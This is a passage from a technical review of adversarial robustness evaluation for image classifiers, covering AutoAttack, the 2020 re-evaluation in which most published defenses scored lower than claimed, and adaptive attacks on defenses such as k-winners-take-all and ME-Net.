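Melis and colleagues added the attacks one at a time and recorded the success rate and the computation required at each stage. They used the same four networks as in their test of random starts. The network that relies on obfuscated gradients is a version of the defense by Xiao and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of images successfully attacked at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, without random starts or gradient averaging.

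| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Xiao et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 64.3 |
| + APGD-T | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 75.6 |
| + FAB-T | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 75.6 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 86.5 |

On the three adversarially trained networks, APGD-T added between 1.5 and 3.6 points. The last two attacks took most of the time but together broke at most one more image. On the WideResNet, the first two attacks finished in 556 seconds and the complete ensemble took 2,449, so the last two used 77% of the running time without changing the result. The pattern was the same under the l2 norm. On the defense by Xiao and colleagues, however, Square Attack added about 11 points.

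These results fit the 2020 data, in which the ensemble rarely gained much on adversarially trained networks. They are weaker evidence against FAB-T in general. FAB-T runs after APGD-T, so a gain of zero shows that it is redundant on these networks, not that it is weak. The only tested network with masked gradients uses the defense by Xiao and colleagues, against which FAB-T had already failed completely in 2020. Melis and colleagues did not test any defense on which FAB-T had been the best single attack.

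They also switched random starts and gradient averaging on and off. With the complete ensemble, neither setting changed the share of broken images by more than 0.2 percentage points on the adversarially trained networks, or 0.5 points on the fourth network.

The result for gradient averaging is weak evidence about its value. None of the four networks is randomized, so repeated passes should give the same gradient. The pass counts also suggest that the experiment didn't average over many passes. On the WideResNet, APGD-CE used 196 passes per image without averaging and 197 with it, but averaging over 20 draws would have taken about 4,000.

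Melis and colleagues recommend using only APGD-CE and APGD-T on standard robust models and running the full ensemble when masked gradients are suspected. This saves a lot of computation, but someone has to decide beforehand which case applies. That person is often the defense's developer, and the usual warning signs can miss a masked gradient. AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model to avoid such decisions. The other two attacks are included as a safeguard, so one would expect them to find nothing on most models.

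Some researchers already use a reduced version of the ensemble. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, leaves out FAB, arguing that it is much less effective than the other attacks and poses no threat to the models tested. Wang also cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, citing *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* as a precedent for dropping FAB and for the shorter runs. Wang's robust accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Wang attributes the difference to borderline images on which the shorter runs fail, and Melis and colleagues' results also suggest that omitting FAB contributes little to it.

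An error of half a point matters when the improvements are small. Wang's defense replaces a network's final layer with one that compares distances between features, and the reported gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 range from 0.4 to 5.6 points. Wang argues that the comparison is fair because every model is tested with the same shortened attack, but that holds only if the attack misses about as many images on the modified networks as on the originals. Wang says the new layer obscures gradients and makes the output jump, which is why the evaluation keeps Square Attack and adds attacks on two substitute models. For a defense of this kind, results from ordinary adversarially trained networks don't reliably show which attacks one can safely leave out.

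## The 2020 re-evaluation of about fifty published defenses

The main evidence for AutoAttack in its original paper is a re-test of existing defenses. Croce and Hein collected 55 image classifiers from 35 defenses, most published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2020. They attacked each classifier and compared its robust accuracy with the figure the defense's developers had reported.

### The models and the comparison

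Of the 55 classifiers, 49 are deterministic and six are randomized. Croce and Hein ran the standard version of AutoAttack with identical settings on all the deterministic ones. For three of the randomized ones, they used the averaged gradients described earlier. They tested the other three, which are variants of one model, with adversarial examples computed without averaging.

The re-evaluation used the data set, norm and $\varepsilon$ from each defense's own evaluation, so the old and new figures are for the same threat model. Of the 49 deterministic models, 43 were trained for l-infinity robustness. These are 31 CIFAR-10 models (25 tested at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and the rest at 0.031, 4/255 or 0.02), nine MNIST models tested at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, two CIFAR-100 models at 8/255, and one ImageNet model at 4/255. The other six are l2 models, five for CIFAR-10 tested at $\varepsilon = 0.5$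 and one for ImageNet tested at $\varepsilon = 3$.

Croce and Hein attacked the whole test set wherever practical. They used 1,000 validation images for ImageNet and 1,000 test images for ME-Net, a randomized defense that is slow to run. A robust accuracy of about 27% on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is small compared with most of the drops on these models.

About 40 of the deterministic models were public. Developers sent four others, and Croce and Hein retrained three with the developers' code. Of the six randomized models, three were public and three came from the developers. Some researchers did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so their defenses are missing from the evaluation.

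The published figures are not exactly comparable with the re-evaluated ones, because a retrained network may differ from the one in the paper and some developers had tested only part of the test set. If a developer measured 50% robust accuracy on 1,000 images, for example, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a difference of about a point between the two figures can be due to chance.

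### Forty-eight of forty-nine

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had published for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

The exception is a CIFAR-10 network by Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack gave 52.84% and the developers had reported 52.81%, a difference of three images out of 10,000. They had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. An image that survives every restart takes 36,000 gradient steps, or about 72,000 passes through the network, compared with about 9,700 passes for AutoAttack.

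The first version of the paper, from March 2020, had a different exception. AutoAttack still used untargeted attacks then, and it gave a robust accuracy of 56.92% on a network by Alayrac and colleagues, compared with a published 56.30%. Alayrac and colleagues had also used 180 restarts of 200 iterations, with 20 restarts to raise the difference $z_t - z_y$ for each of the nine wrong classes $t$. After Croce and Hein switched to targeted attacks, AutoAttack's figure for this network fell to 56.03%, just below the published one. The network by Qin and colleagues was not yet in the collection in March.

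The final paper is inconsistent about these counts. Croce and Hein report one exception in the abstract and results, but two exceptions and five restarts in the introduction. The five restarts are left over from the first version, which used that number for every gradient-based attack. The second exception is harder to explain, because the first version also had only one. Perhaps the sentence dates from a stage when the collection had already grown but the attacks were still untargeted. The networks by Alayrac and by Qin could then both have scored above their published figures.

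The share of large drops depends on which defenses are included. The first version covered 33 deterministic models, 13 of which (39%) lost more than 10 points. None of the 16 models added later lost that much, so the share fell to 27%.

### Small corrections and collapses

The count of 48 out of 49 includes both small and large drops. For 36 models, AutoAttack's figure is less than 10 points below the published one, with a median drop of 2.9 points. For the other 13, the drop ranges from 11.5 to 64.3 points, with a median of 31.4. The median drop over all 49 models is 3.9 points, but the average is more than 10 because the 13 large drops make up over three quarters of the total.

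The table shows ten cases, ordered by the size of the drop. All figures are percentages. The two PGD columns give the results of ordinary PGD with momentum, a step size of $\varepsilon/4$, 100 iterations and five restarts, first with the cross-entropy loss and then with the CW loss. The networks are for CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ unless noted otherwise.

| Network | Published | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, CW | AutoAttack | Change |
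|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin et al. | 52.81 | 55.47 | 55.11 | 52.84 | +0.03 |
| Carmon et al. | 62.5 | 61.79 | 60.69 | 59.53 | −2.97 |
| Mądry et al. | 47.04 | 44.81 | 45.77 | 44.04 | −3.00 |
| Rice et al., CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 20.52 | 20.22 | 18.95 | −9.15 |
| Pang et al. (2020), with adversarial training | 55.0 | 56.01 | 44.36 | 43.48 | −11.52 |
| Pang et al. (2020), without adversarial training | 31.4 | 85.72 | 0.53 | 0.00 | −31.40 |
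| Mustafa et al. | 32.32 | 13.33 | 14.66 | 0.28 | −32.04 |
| Xiao et al., ε = 0.031 | 52.4 | 36.04 | 35.31 | 18.50 | −33.90 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.06 | 65.76 | 26.93 | −39.97 |
| Taghanaki et al., MNIST | 64.25 | 20.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −64.25 |

Ten points is a convenient but arbitrary dividing line. The CIFAR-100 network by Rice and colleagues lost slightly less than ten points, but that was almost a third of its published robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network by Pang and colleagues lost slightly more than ten points, which was about a fifth of its published figure.

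Most of the 36 models with smaller drops use some form of adversarial training, and their developers' claims still hold, though in a weaker form. For example, AutoAttack found no adversarial examples for 44% of the test images on Mądry and colleagues' network, which is close to the published robust accuracy of 47%.

The small drops have more than one cause. Ordinary PGD already accounts for about three quarters of the drop on Mądry and colleagues' network, so most of the correction comes from running a familiar attack more thoroughly. The same is true of the CIFAR-100 network by Rice and colleagues. But on a network by Hendrycks and colleagues, the same PGD gave a robust accuracy of 57.14%, almost exactly the published 57.4%, and the rest of the drop to 54.92% required AutoAttack's other attacks and losses.

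Some of these corrections were already known. Mądry's group maintained public leaderboards for attacks on its CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks, and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had public leaderboards too. Croce and Hein list the best results at the time.

| Network | Published | Best known attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al., CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.03 | 44.04 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.43 | 53.07 | 53.08 |
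| Mądry et al., MNIST | 89.62 | 88.25 | 88.50 |
| TRADES, MNIST | 95.60 | 93.33 | 92.81 |

On both CIFAR-10 networks, one standard run of AutoAttack came within one image of the best submitted result. These were the most heavily attacked models in the field, and some of the competing attacks had used large amounts of computation.

Zhang and colleagues trained one of the 36 models, an MNIST network, to make its robustness easy to certify, and reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, so the published figure was at least 2.4 points too high. The certified robust accuracy, a proven lower bound, is 93.32%, so AutoAttack's own figure is at most 0.64 points too high.

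### Why the other defenses collapsed

The 13 large drops come from ten defenses. Leading conferences had accepted eight of them, and ICLR 2020 had rejected the other two. Croce and Hein's results for ordinary PGD and for AutoAttack's components show what a better test would have needed, although Croce and Hein did not reconstruct each original test.

A stronger run of ordinary PGD would have been enough for four of the models. These are the network by Mustafa and colleagues, whose method restricts the internal features a network can produce; the network that Chan and colleagues trained with gradient regularization; and two ensembles by Pang and colleagues (2019), each made up of three networks trained to differ from one another.

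Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD with the cross-entropy loss on all four defenses. Every version, including those with a poor step size, gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had published.

| Network | Published | Weakest PGD version | Strongest PGD version | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa et al. | 32.32 | 17.06 | 4.39 | 0.28 |
| Chan et al. | 15.5 | 9.67 | 1.89 | 0.26 |
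| Pang et al. (2019), first ensemble, ε = 0.02 | 34.0 | 17.23 | 5.44 | 1.02 |
| Pang et al. (2019), second ensemble, ε = 0.02 | 30.4 | 3.37 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The developers had probably used too few iterations or restarts. Showing that these defenses were weak did not require a new loss or a combination of attacks. However, the network by Chan and colleagues is one of the three that Croce and Hein retrained, so part of its drop may come from differences between the original and retrained networks.

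Pang and colleagues (2020) proposed a replacement for the softmax cross-entropy loss in training. Against their network without adversarial training, PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 85.72% of the images correctly classified. Switching to the CW loss, a standard alternative, reduced this to 0.53%. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4%, so their attack must have been stronger than ordinary cross-entropy PGD, but it still missed many adversarial examples that PGD on the CW loss found.

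Their adversarially trained version shows the same weakness in a milder form. The published 55.0% is close to the 56.01% measured by PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but switching to the CW loss lowers it to 44.36%, less than a point above AutoAttack's result. The network is still substantially robust, probably because of the adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it scores slightly below Mądry and colleagues' network, so the new training loss brought no visible advantage.

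The MNIST defense by Taghanaki and colleagues passes a network's features through an extra mapping designed to weaken the effect of perturbations. A more thorough cross-entropy attack would have lowered its published robust accuracy from 64.25% to about 20%, and all six PGD versions with the CW loss lowered it to zero. This is the largest drop of the 49, but it too was measured on a retrained network. A difference in training could explain a few percentage points of the drop, but hardly all of it.

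Five models use feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial training or bilateral adversarial training, the defenses in which Ma and colleagues later found imbalanced gradients. The models' published robust accuracies are all within 4 points of those obtained using Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which suggests that the developers had relied on that loss or on attacks that were no stronger.

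PGD with the CW loss, the standard alternative, would not have revealed the problem in these cases. Across the five models, it came at most 5.3 points below the published figure, while AutoAttack came 23 to 40 points below it. On the network by Wang and Zhang in the table of ten cases, PGD with the CW loss left 65.76% of the images correctly classified, about a point below the published 66.9%. Developers who tried both losses would have taken the agreement as confirmation. Even the untargeted version of FAB, with five restarts, exposed much more of the weakness, coming within 5 points of AutoAttack's figure on all five models.

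Xiao and colleagues' discontinuous defense, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. The developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but even ordinary PGD, a gradient-based attack, lowered it to about 36%. The strongest gradient-based attack in the evaluation, Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss, lowered it to 31.27%, almost 13 points above AutoAttack's result. Only Square Attack, which uses no gradients, came close to AutoAttack's result on its own.

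Tramèr and colleagues independently broke k-winners-take-all and both of Pang and colleagues' defenses in the same year, using attacks they designed for each one. They also report that almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without considering how to change it for the new one. A paper could therefore include a section on adaptive attacks and still report a robustness figure that a standard attack would have refuted.

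### The randomized models

The six randomized models come from three defenses. Wang and colleagues built an ensemble of five residual networks. ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image by matrix estimation before classifying it. JEM, by Grathwohl and colleagues, is a classifier that also works as a generative model. The number after its name is how many random refinement steps it applies to an image before classifying it. Croce and Hein tested the three JEM models at two values of $\varepsilon$, so the six models give nine comparisons.

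| Model | Published, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Published, ε = 4/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang et al. | 51.48 | 45.56 | | |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 52.8 | 26.3 | | |
| ME-Net, without adversarial training | 40.8 | 18.2 | | |
| JEM-0 | 19.8 | 6.36 | 50.8 | 42.55 |
| JEM-1 | 41.8 | 8.15 | 67.1 | 45.49 |
| JEM-10 | 47.6 | 9.92 | 72.6 | 47.97 |

AutoAttack's figure is lower in all nine comparisons, and by more than 10 points in seven of them. Large drops were thus much more common than among the deterministic models, but six of the nine comparisons involve the same defense, so they are far from independent. Tramèr and colleagues also broke ME-Net.

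The published JEM figures are less exact than the others. Grathwohl and colleagues had mostly shown their results as curves, so Croce and Hein estimated the values at 4/255 and 8/255 from the few numbers in the paper's tables. An error of a few points would not change the conclusion at 8/255, where JEM-10 dropped by almost 38 points.

The JEM results also cast doubt on the benefit of the random refinement. In the published figures at 8/255, ten refinement steps raised robust accuracy by almost 28 points over no refinement, but under AutoAttack the gain is less than 4 points. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the adversarial examples for JEM-1 and JEM-10 came from an attack on JEM-0, and a direct attack on the refined models might fool them on more images.

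### A different ranking

The re-evaluation changed the ranking of the defenses as well as their robust accuracies. The table shows how some of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ rank by published robust accuracy and by the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack.

| Network | Published | Rank | AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu (adversarial interpolation) | 68.7 | 1 | 36.45 | 17 |
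| Wang and Zhang (bilateral), first network | 66.9 | 2 | 26.93 | 22 |
| Carmon et al. | 62.5 | 3 | 59.53 | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang (feature scattering) | 60.6 | 4 | 36.64 | 16 |
| Wang and Zhang (bilateral), second network | 58.6 | 5 | 29.35 | 21 |
| Kim and Wang (sensible) | 57.23 | 8 | 34.22 | 19 |
| Alayrac et al. | 56.30 | 9 | 56.03 | 2 |
| Qin et al. | 52.81 | 13 | 52.84 | 5 |
| Mądry et al. | 47.04 | 17 | 44.04 | 10 |

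Under AutoAttack, four of the five networks with the highest published robust accuracy fell to 16th place or lower. The fifth, by Carmon and colleagues, stayed near the top. Sixteen networks had higher published robust accuracy than the one by Mądry and colleagues, which used the standard method from 2017, but seven of the sixteen were less robust than it under AutoAttack.

The published ranking also put careful developers at a disadvantage. Alayrac and colleagues and Qin and colleagues had tested their networks with 180 restarts, so their figures looked mediocre next to those from weaker tests. When all networks were tested with the same attacks, theirs rose seven and eight places, although their robust accuracies hardly changed.

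The seven networks with the highest clean accuracy, from 89.98% to 93.79%, all lost more than 15 points of robust accuracy in the re-evaluation. Several had seemed highly robust with little of the loss in clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. After the re-evaluation, Carmon and colleagues' network had the best combination of the two, with 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy, and Alayrac and colleagues' network came second. Both were adversarially trained with additional unlabeled images, and Croce and Hein describe extra training data as a real improvement. Network size was a less reliable guide to robustness. A small ResNet-18 by Wong and colleagues reached 43.21% robust accuracy, compared with 41.47% for a much larger WideResNet by Shafahi and colleagues.

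On MNIST, the robust accuracy of a defense by Atzmon and colleagues fell from the published 97.35% to 90.85%, and the defense dropped from first place to fifth. Networks by Zhang and colleagues and by Gowal and colleagues, both trained so that their robustness could be proved, took the top two places.

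## What the re-evaluation establishes and what it does not

The 2020 results show almost beyond doubt that the published figures were too high. They provide much less evidence about how accurate AutoAttack's figures are, how robust the surviving defenses are, and whether the ideas behind the failed ones have any value.

### The published figures

Anyone can confirm that a published figure was too high, without trusting AutoAttack, by checking the images it counts as broken. For Carmon and colleagues' network, these images make up 40.47% of the test set, so its robust accuracy is at most 59.53%, below the published 62.5%. For a deterministic network, this is close to a proof that the published figure was too high, provided that the network is the one the developers tested and both figures refer to the same images.

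Neither condition always holds, and Croce and Hein do not list which developers used only part of the test set. Even if every developer had used only 1,000 images, a drop of more than 3.2 points would exceed two standard errors. Of the 49 deterministic networks, 27 lost more than that. Two of these, by Taghanaki and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues, are retrained networks, but neither small samples nor retraining can easily explain the other 25 drops. Four corrections are below one point, and each of them proves an error only if the developers used the full test set.

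A randomized model can classify the same altered image differently each time, so a single misclassification is not conclusive. But the standard deviation of AutoAttack's result over five runs was at most 0.85 points, while the smallest drop from the published robust accuracy was 5.9 points. The published JEM figures are estimates from incomplete tables, but the smallest JEM drop is about 8 points, so an estimate would have to be too high by about that much to explain it.

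Tramèr and colleagues also provide outside confirmation. They attacked thirteen defenses, four of which are also in Croce and Hein's collection, and sent their results to the developers before publication. One group did not respond, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

A published figure may still be correct for the attack that produced it, such as a report that 60% of the images survived a particular PGD attack. The re-evaluation shows only that the figure is wrong as an estimate of robust accuracy, which is how readers use it when they compare defenses.

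### How close are the new figures?

AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy, so a corrected figure may still be too high, even after a large correction. The possible error is known to be small for seven networks. On six of them, AutoAttack left between 0.00% and 1.02% of the images correctly classified, and since robust accuracy cannot be negative, those figures are off by at most about one point. On the seventh, the MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues, the certified robust accuracy limits the error to 0.64 points. Croce and Hein give no lower bound for the other 42 networks.

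Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all defense shows how large the error can be. An ordinary network passes on every positive activation in a layer and sets the negative ones to zero. This defense passes on only the $k$ largest:

$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } \mathbf{y}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer has three activations, 0.90, 0.51 and 0.50, and $k = 2$. The next layer receives (0.90, 0.51, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third activation to 0.52, the next layer receives (0.90, 0, 0.52) instead. The gradient at the original image does not reflect this jump, because it is computed with the current winners fixed. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the difference between the correct logit and the largest other logit along a random direction. The difference repeatedly stayed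 roughly constant and then jumped, all within a change of 0.1% of the colour range, while the threat model allows about 3%.

The table shows the results for the network in Croce and Hein's collection, a DenseNet-121 with 79.28% clean accuracy, at $\varepsilon = 0.031$.

| Test | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Published by Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 |
| FAB-T | 79.28 |
| APGD-T | 32.34 |
| Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries | 20.44 |
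| AutoAttack | 18.50 |
| Square Attack, ten runs of 10,000 queries, 500 images | 8.0 |
| Square Attack, 30 runs | 7.40 |

The 8.0% comes from the appendix to the AutoAttack paper, and Croce and colleagues reported the 7.40% a few months later in the RobustBench paper. AutoAttack's figure was therefore at least 11 points too high, and more than half of the robustness it reported did not exist. More runs of an attack that AutoAttack already contains were enough to show this.

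Square Attack is random, so repeating it can break images that survived earlier runs, but the gains shrink quickly. If every image had the same 20% chance of surviving a run, two runs would leave about 4% unbroken. Ten longer runs left 8%, so some images must be much harder to break than others, and further runs might keep lowering the figure slowly.

Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for this defense. They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack's successes seemed to come by chance. They then replaced the gradient at the current image with the average gradient over 20,000 copies of the image, each with random noise of standard deviation 8/255 added. Averaging largely cancels the jumps in the loss and preserves its general slope. After 100 steps, the new attack had reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 0.16%, compared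 with the claimed 50.0%.

That network was a ResNet-18, tested at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so the 0.16% is not a bound for the DenseNet. The attack also evaluates the model at least two million times per image, about 200 times as many as a complete run of AutoAttack. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a software tutorial, shows the effect on a small scale with a ResNet-18 that uses the same defense. Plain PGD left three of five images correctly classified, even when it kept the best point of each run, and averaging over 300 samples left one.

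Square Attack beat every white-box attack on this network, a sign in AutoAttack's own results that its figure might be far off. Because of this case, Croce and colleagues made the program print a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the white-box attacks achieve. The warning does not prove that the figure is far off. Square Attack also beat the best white-box attack by 0.9 points on Zhang and colleagues' MNIST network, where AutoAttack's figure is known to be nearly exact.

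### The other defenses that both groups attacked

The four shared defenses allow a rough comparison between a fixed set of attacks and hand-designed attacks. The starting figures in the table come either from the developers or from standard attacks that Tramèr and colleagues ran first. All figures are percentages.

| Defense | Published | AutoAttack | Starting figure | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
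| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 18.50 | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Pang et al. (2020), without adversarial training | 31.4 | 0.00 | 24 | under 0.5 |
| Pang et al. (2019), second ensemble | 30.4 | 0.00 | 48.4 | 0 |
| ME-Net, without adversarial training | 40.8 | 18.2 | 35 | 15 |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 52.8 | 26.3 | 50 | 32 |

The two groups used different values of $\varepsilon$ for the ensemble defense, 0.02 for AutoAttack and 0.01 for the adaptive attack, and they may not have used the same network for every defense. Even so, AutoAttack clearly did worse only on k-winners-take-all. It broke both of Pang and colleagues' defenses completely without knowing how they work. On ME-Net, the adaptive attack gave a robust accuracy 3 points lower on one model, and AutoAttack gave one 6 points lower on the other. Like AutoAttack, an adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and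 an expert can miss adversarial examples that a standard program finds.

One reviewer of Tramèr and colleagues' paper pointed to AutoAttack and asked why query-based black-box attacks would not defeat all thirteen defenses (NeurIPS, 2020). Repeated runs of Square Attack come fairly close to defeating k-winners-take-all. Randomized defenses are harder to defeat this way, and ME-Net's developers had already tried two black-box attacks on it without success. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked ME-Net using gradients averaged over 40 random masks.

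Later results suggest that k-winners-take-all is not the only exception. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues used a program to search for the best combination of known attacks, losses and changes to the network, such as removing a layer that hides the gradient. On 10 of 24 defenses, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 the two were about equally strong. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) tests 47 l-infinity defenses with another automatic attack and treats an evaluation as more reliable if it lowers accuracy further. This criterion can rank two attacks, but the lower accuracy is still only an upper bound on the defense's true robust accuracy.

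### Defenses that do well

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, so a defense that fails it should not count as robust, but passing does not establish robustness. How strongly a good result supports a defense depends on how often weak defenses also get one. The re-evaluation could not measure this because it compared AutoAttack's figures with published ones, and the true figures are unknown for most of the networks.

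AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even though its attacks are varied and one of them, Square Attack, needs no gradients. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack worked as a safeguard, but the AutoAttack result was still more than twice the true value. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites the same two features to argue that its AutoAttack results are unlikely to be inflated by obfuscated gradients. That conclusion is plausible for a variant of adversarial training, but it is too strong as a general rule.

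A developer can add checks of a different kind that take little effort. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of a defense based on error-correcting codes because its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 0.5. An attacker with that limit can turn every image into the same uniform grey, since no colour value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. The classifier then gives every image the same answer, which is right only 10% of the time on a balanced ten-class data set. An attack that leaves 40% accuracy must therefore be missing adversarial examples, and it is probably missing them at smaller limits too. The developers had reported 57% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, and a better attack reduced it to less than 5%.

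### From 35 defenses to the whole field

The count of 48 out of 49 is weak evidence about the quality of the original tests, because a stronger attack will usually lower the measured robust accuracy slightly even when the developers were careful. The number of large drops is more informative.

Networks from the same paper tend to share its flaws, so it is better to count papers than networks. Of the 35 defenses, including the three randomized ones, 12 (about a third) had at least one model that lost more than ten points, compared with 27% of the deterministic networks.

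It is harder to say whether a third of all defenses from those years had this problem. Croce and Hein took mostly recent papers from leading conferences, and they say their collection is not exhaustive. Conferences favour high robustness figures, which can result from a good defense or a weak test, so choosing from accepted papers may favour overestimates. Leaving out the models they could not obtain may bias the count in the other direction, because a defense that nobody else can run is more likely to keep an inflated figure. The number of missing defenses is unknown, so there is no way to calculate how much they could change the result.

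Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they examined, but this is not a failure rate for the field either. They chose accepted papers that each illustrated a different idea, and kept only one when they expected two defenses to fail in the same way. They published every case they selected, so they did not choose the thirteen based on the results. Their collection also covers more kinds of defense, including methods that detect and reject adversarial inputs and one for speech recognition, while Croce and Hein tested only image classifiers under the l-infinity and l2 norms.

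Both studies describe defenses from about 2018 to 2020. They cannot show how common overestimates became once developers began to use AutoAttack themselves.

### What caused the overestimates

Croce and Hein's results suggest that short or badly tuned PGD runs, unsuitable losses and missing gradient-free attacks caused the original tests to overestimate robustness. But Croce and Hein did not repeat those tests and could not determine how much each flaw contributed.

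Tramèr and colleagues measured this for an ensemble by Pang and colleagues (2019). They started with the developers' evaluation code and made one change after another. The final attack in the table, by Brendel and Bethge, starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

| Change, added to the previous ones | Accuracy left at ε = 0.01 (%) |
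|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 iterations | 48 |
| Step size three times as large | 26 |
| 50 iterations | 20 |
| 250 iterations | 10 |
| Three runs per image | 7 |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack | 5 |
| Several runs of that attack | 0 |

The longer step and the extra iterations account for 38 of the 48 points. The original attack used steps of $\varepsilon/10$, so in ten iterations it could change a colour value by at most $\varepsilon$, half the width of the permitted range. A run that began at a random point near one edge could never reach the other. This probably explains why the attack tended to work better from the original image, in the middle of the range, than from a random point, a pattern in the published results that Tramèr and colleagues found odd. Auto-PGD avoids this mistake because its first step is $2\varepsilon$.

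The choice of loss mattered most in attacking Pang and colleagues' 2020 defense. The highest logit was usually near 0 and all the others near −200, which makes the cross-entropy gradient almost useless. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The network classifies an image by finding the nearest of ten fixed points, one per class, in its feature space. Tramèr and colleagues therefore made the attack move the image's features directly towards each wrong class's point, which brought accuracy below 0.5%. They left readers to test whether PGD with the CW loss could do the same. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, that attack reduced accuracy to 0.53% on their copy of the defense.

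These cases support Tramèr and colleagues' view that the problem was method, not missing technology. The developers could have used larger steps, more iterations and the CW loss. The k-winners-take-all case supports this view less clearly. Xiao and colleagues had tested attacks transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack, but they had not tried any attack that queries the defended network directly.

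### Refuted figures and refuted ideas

A defense can lose most of its published robustness and still contain a useful idea. Tramèr and colleagues say they are not claiming that the techniques they broke have no merit. To judge the idea, one has to train the same network with and without it, then compare the two versions under equally strong attacks.

By that standard, k-winners-take-all fails. Tramèr and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training keeps over 40% robust accuracy, and that adding the defense reduces this to 0.16%. A likely reason is that the jumps also weaken the attack used during training, so the network never learns from strong adversarial examples.

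The re-evaluation of ME-Net showed that its published figure was wrong and that masking at test time added little, but it also gave some support to the idea behind its training. Combined with adversarial training, ME-Net kept 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone gave over 40% with the same architecture. Tramèr and colleagues also took the ME-Net model that had no adversarial training, removed the random masking and reconstruction, and attacked the remaining classifier. They could not get its accuracy below 10% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which they found remarkable for a network with standard training. They took this as support for the developers' intuition that learning from masked images makes a network somewhat more robust.

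Croce and Hein's table can rarely settle such questions, because its networks differ in size, training data and clean accuracy. For example, Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-32 from 2020 scores slightly below Mądry and colleagues' much larger WideResNet-34-10. The table has no ResNet-32 with ordinary adversarial training to compare with Pang and colleagues' network.

One of Wang and Zhang's networks, trained with bilateral adversarial training, has 92.80% clean and 29.35% robust accuracy, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The re-evaluation refutes the claim that the method gives high robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Someone who cares mainly about clean accuracy might still prefer Wang and Zhang's network. Ordinary adversarial training with a smaller $\varepsilon$ might give the same combination of clean and robust accuracy,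 but Croce and Hein did not test that.

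## Defenses on which AutoAttack gives too high a figure

AutoAttack is a standard evaluation that runs the same attacks on every model. An adaptive evaluation tailors the attack to one defense, for example by changing the loss or attacking only part of the network. In its description, copied on Ecosyste.ms, RobustBench describes the two as complementary and invites adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack prints a warning.

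AutoAttack's largest known errors occur on defenses that change what happens while the model classifies an image. Most of the models in the 2020 re-evaluation use adversarial training, which changes how a network learns its weights. The finished network still classifies images in the ordinary way, so an adaptive attack usually has little to adapt to.

### What AutoAttack assumes about a model

Croce and Hein instruct users to supply a model that takes pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns logits, which are needed to compute the DLR loss.

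The attacks also depend on the model returning the same scores each time it is given the same image, because Auto-PGD and Square Attack both compare scores from successive steps to determine the next step.

Three of the four attacks need a gradient that leads toward an adversarial example. A gradient of normal size can still lead away from every adversarial example within the allowed perturbation.

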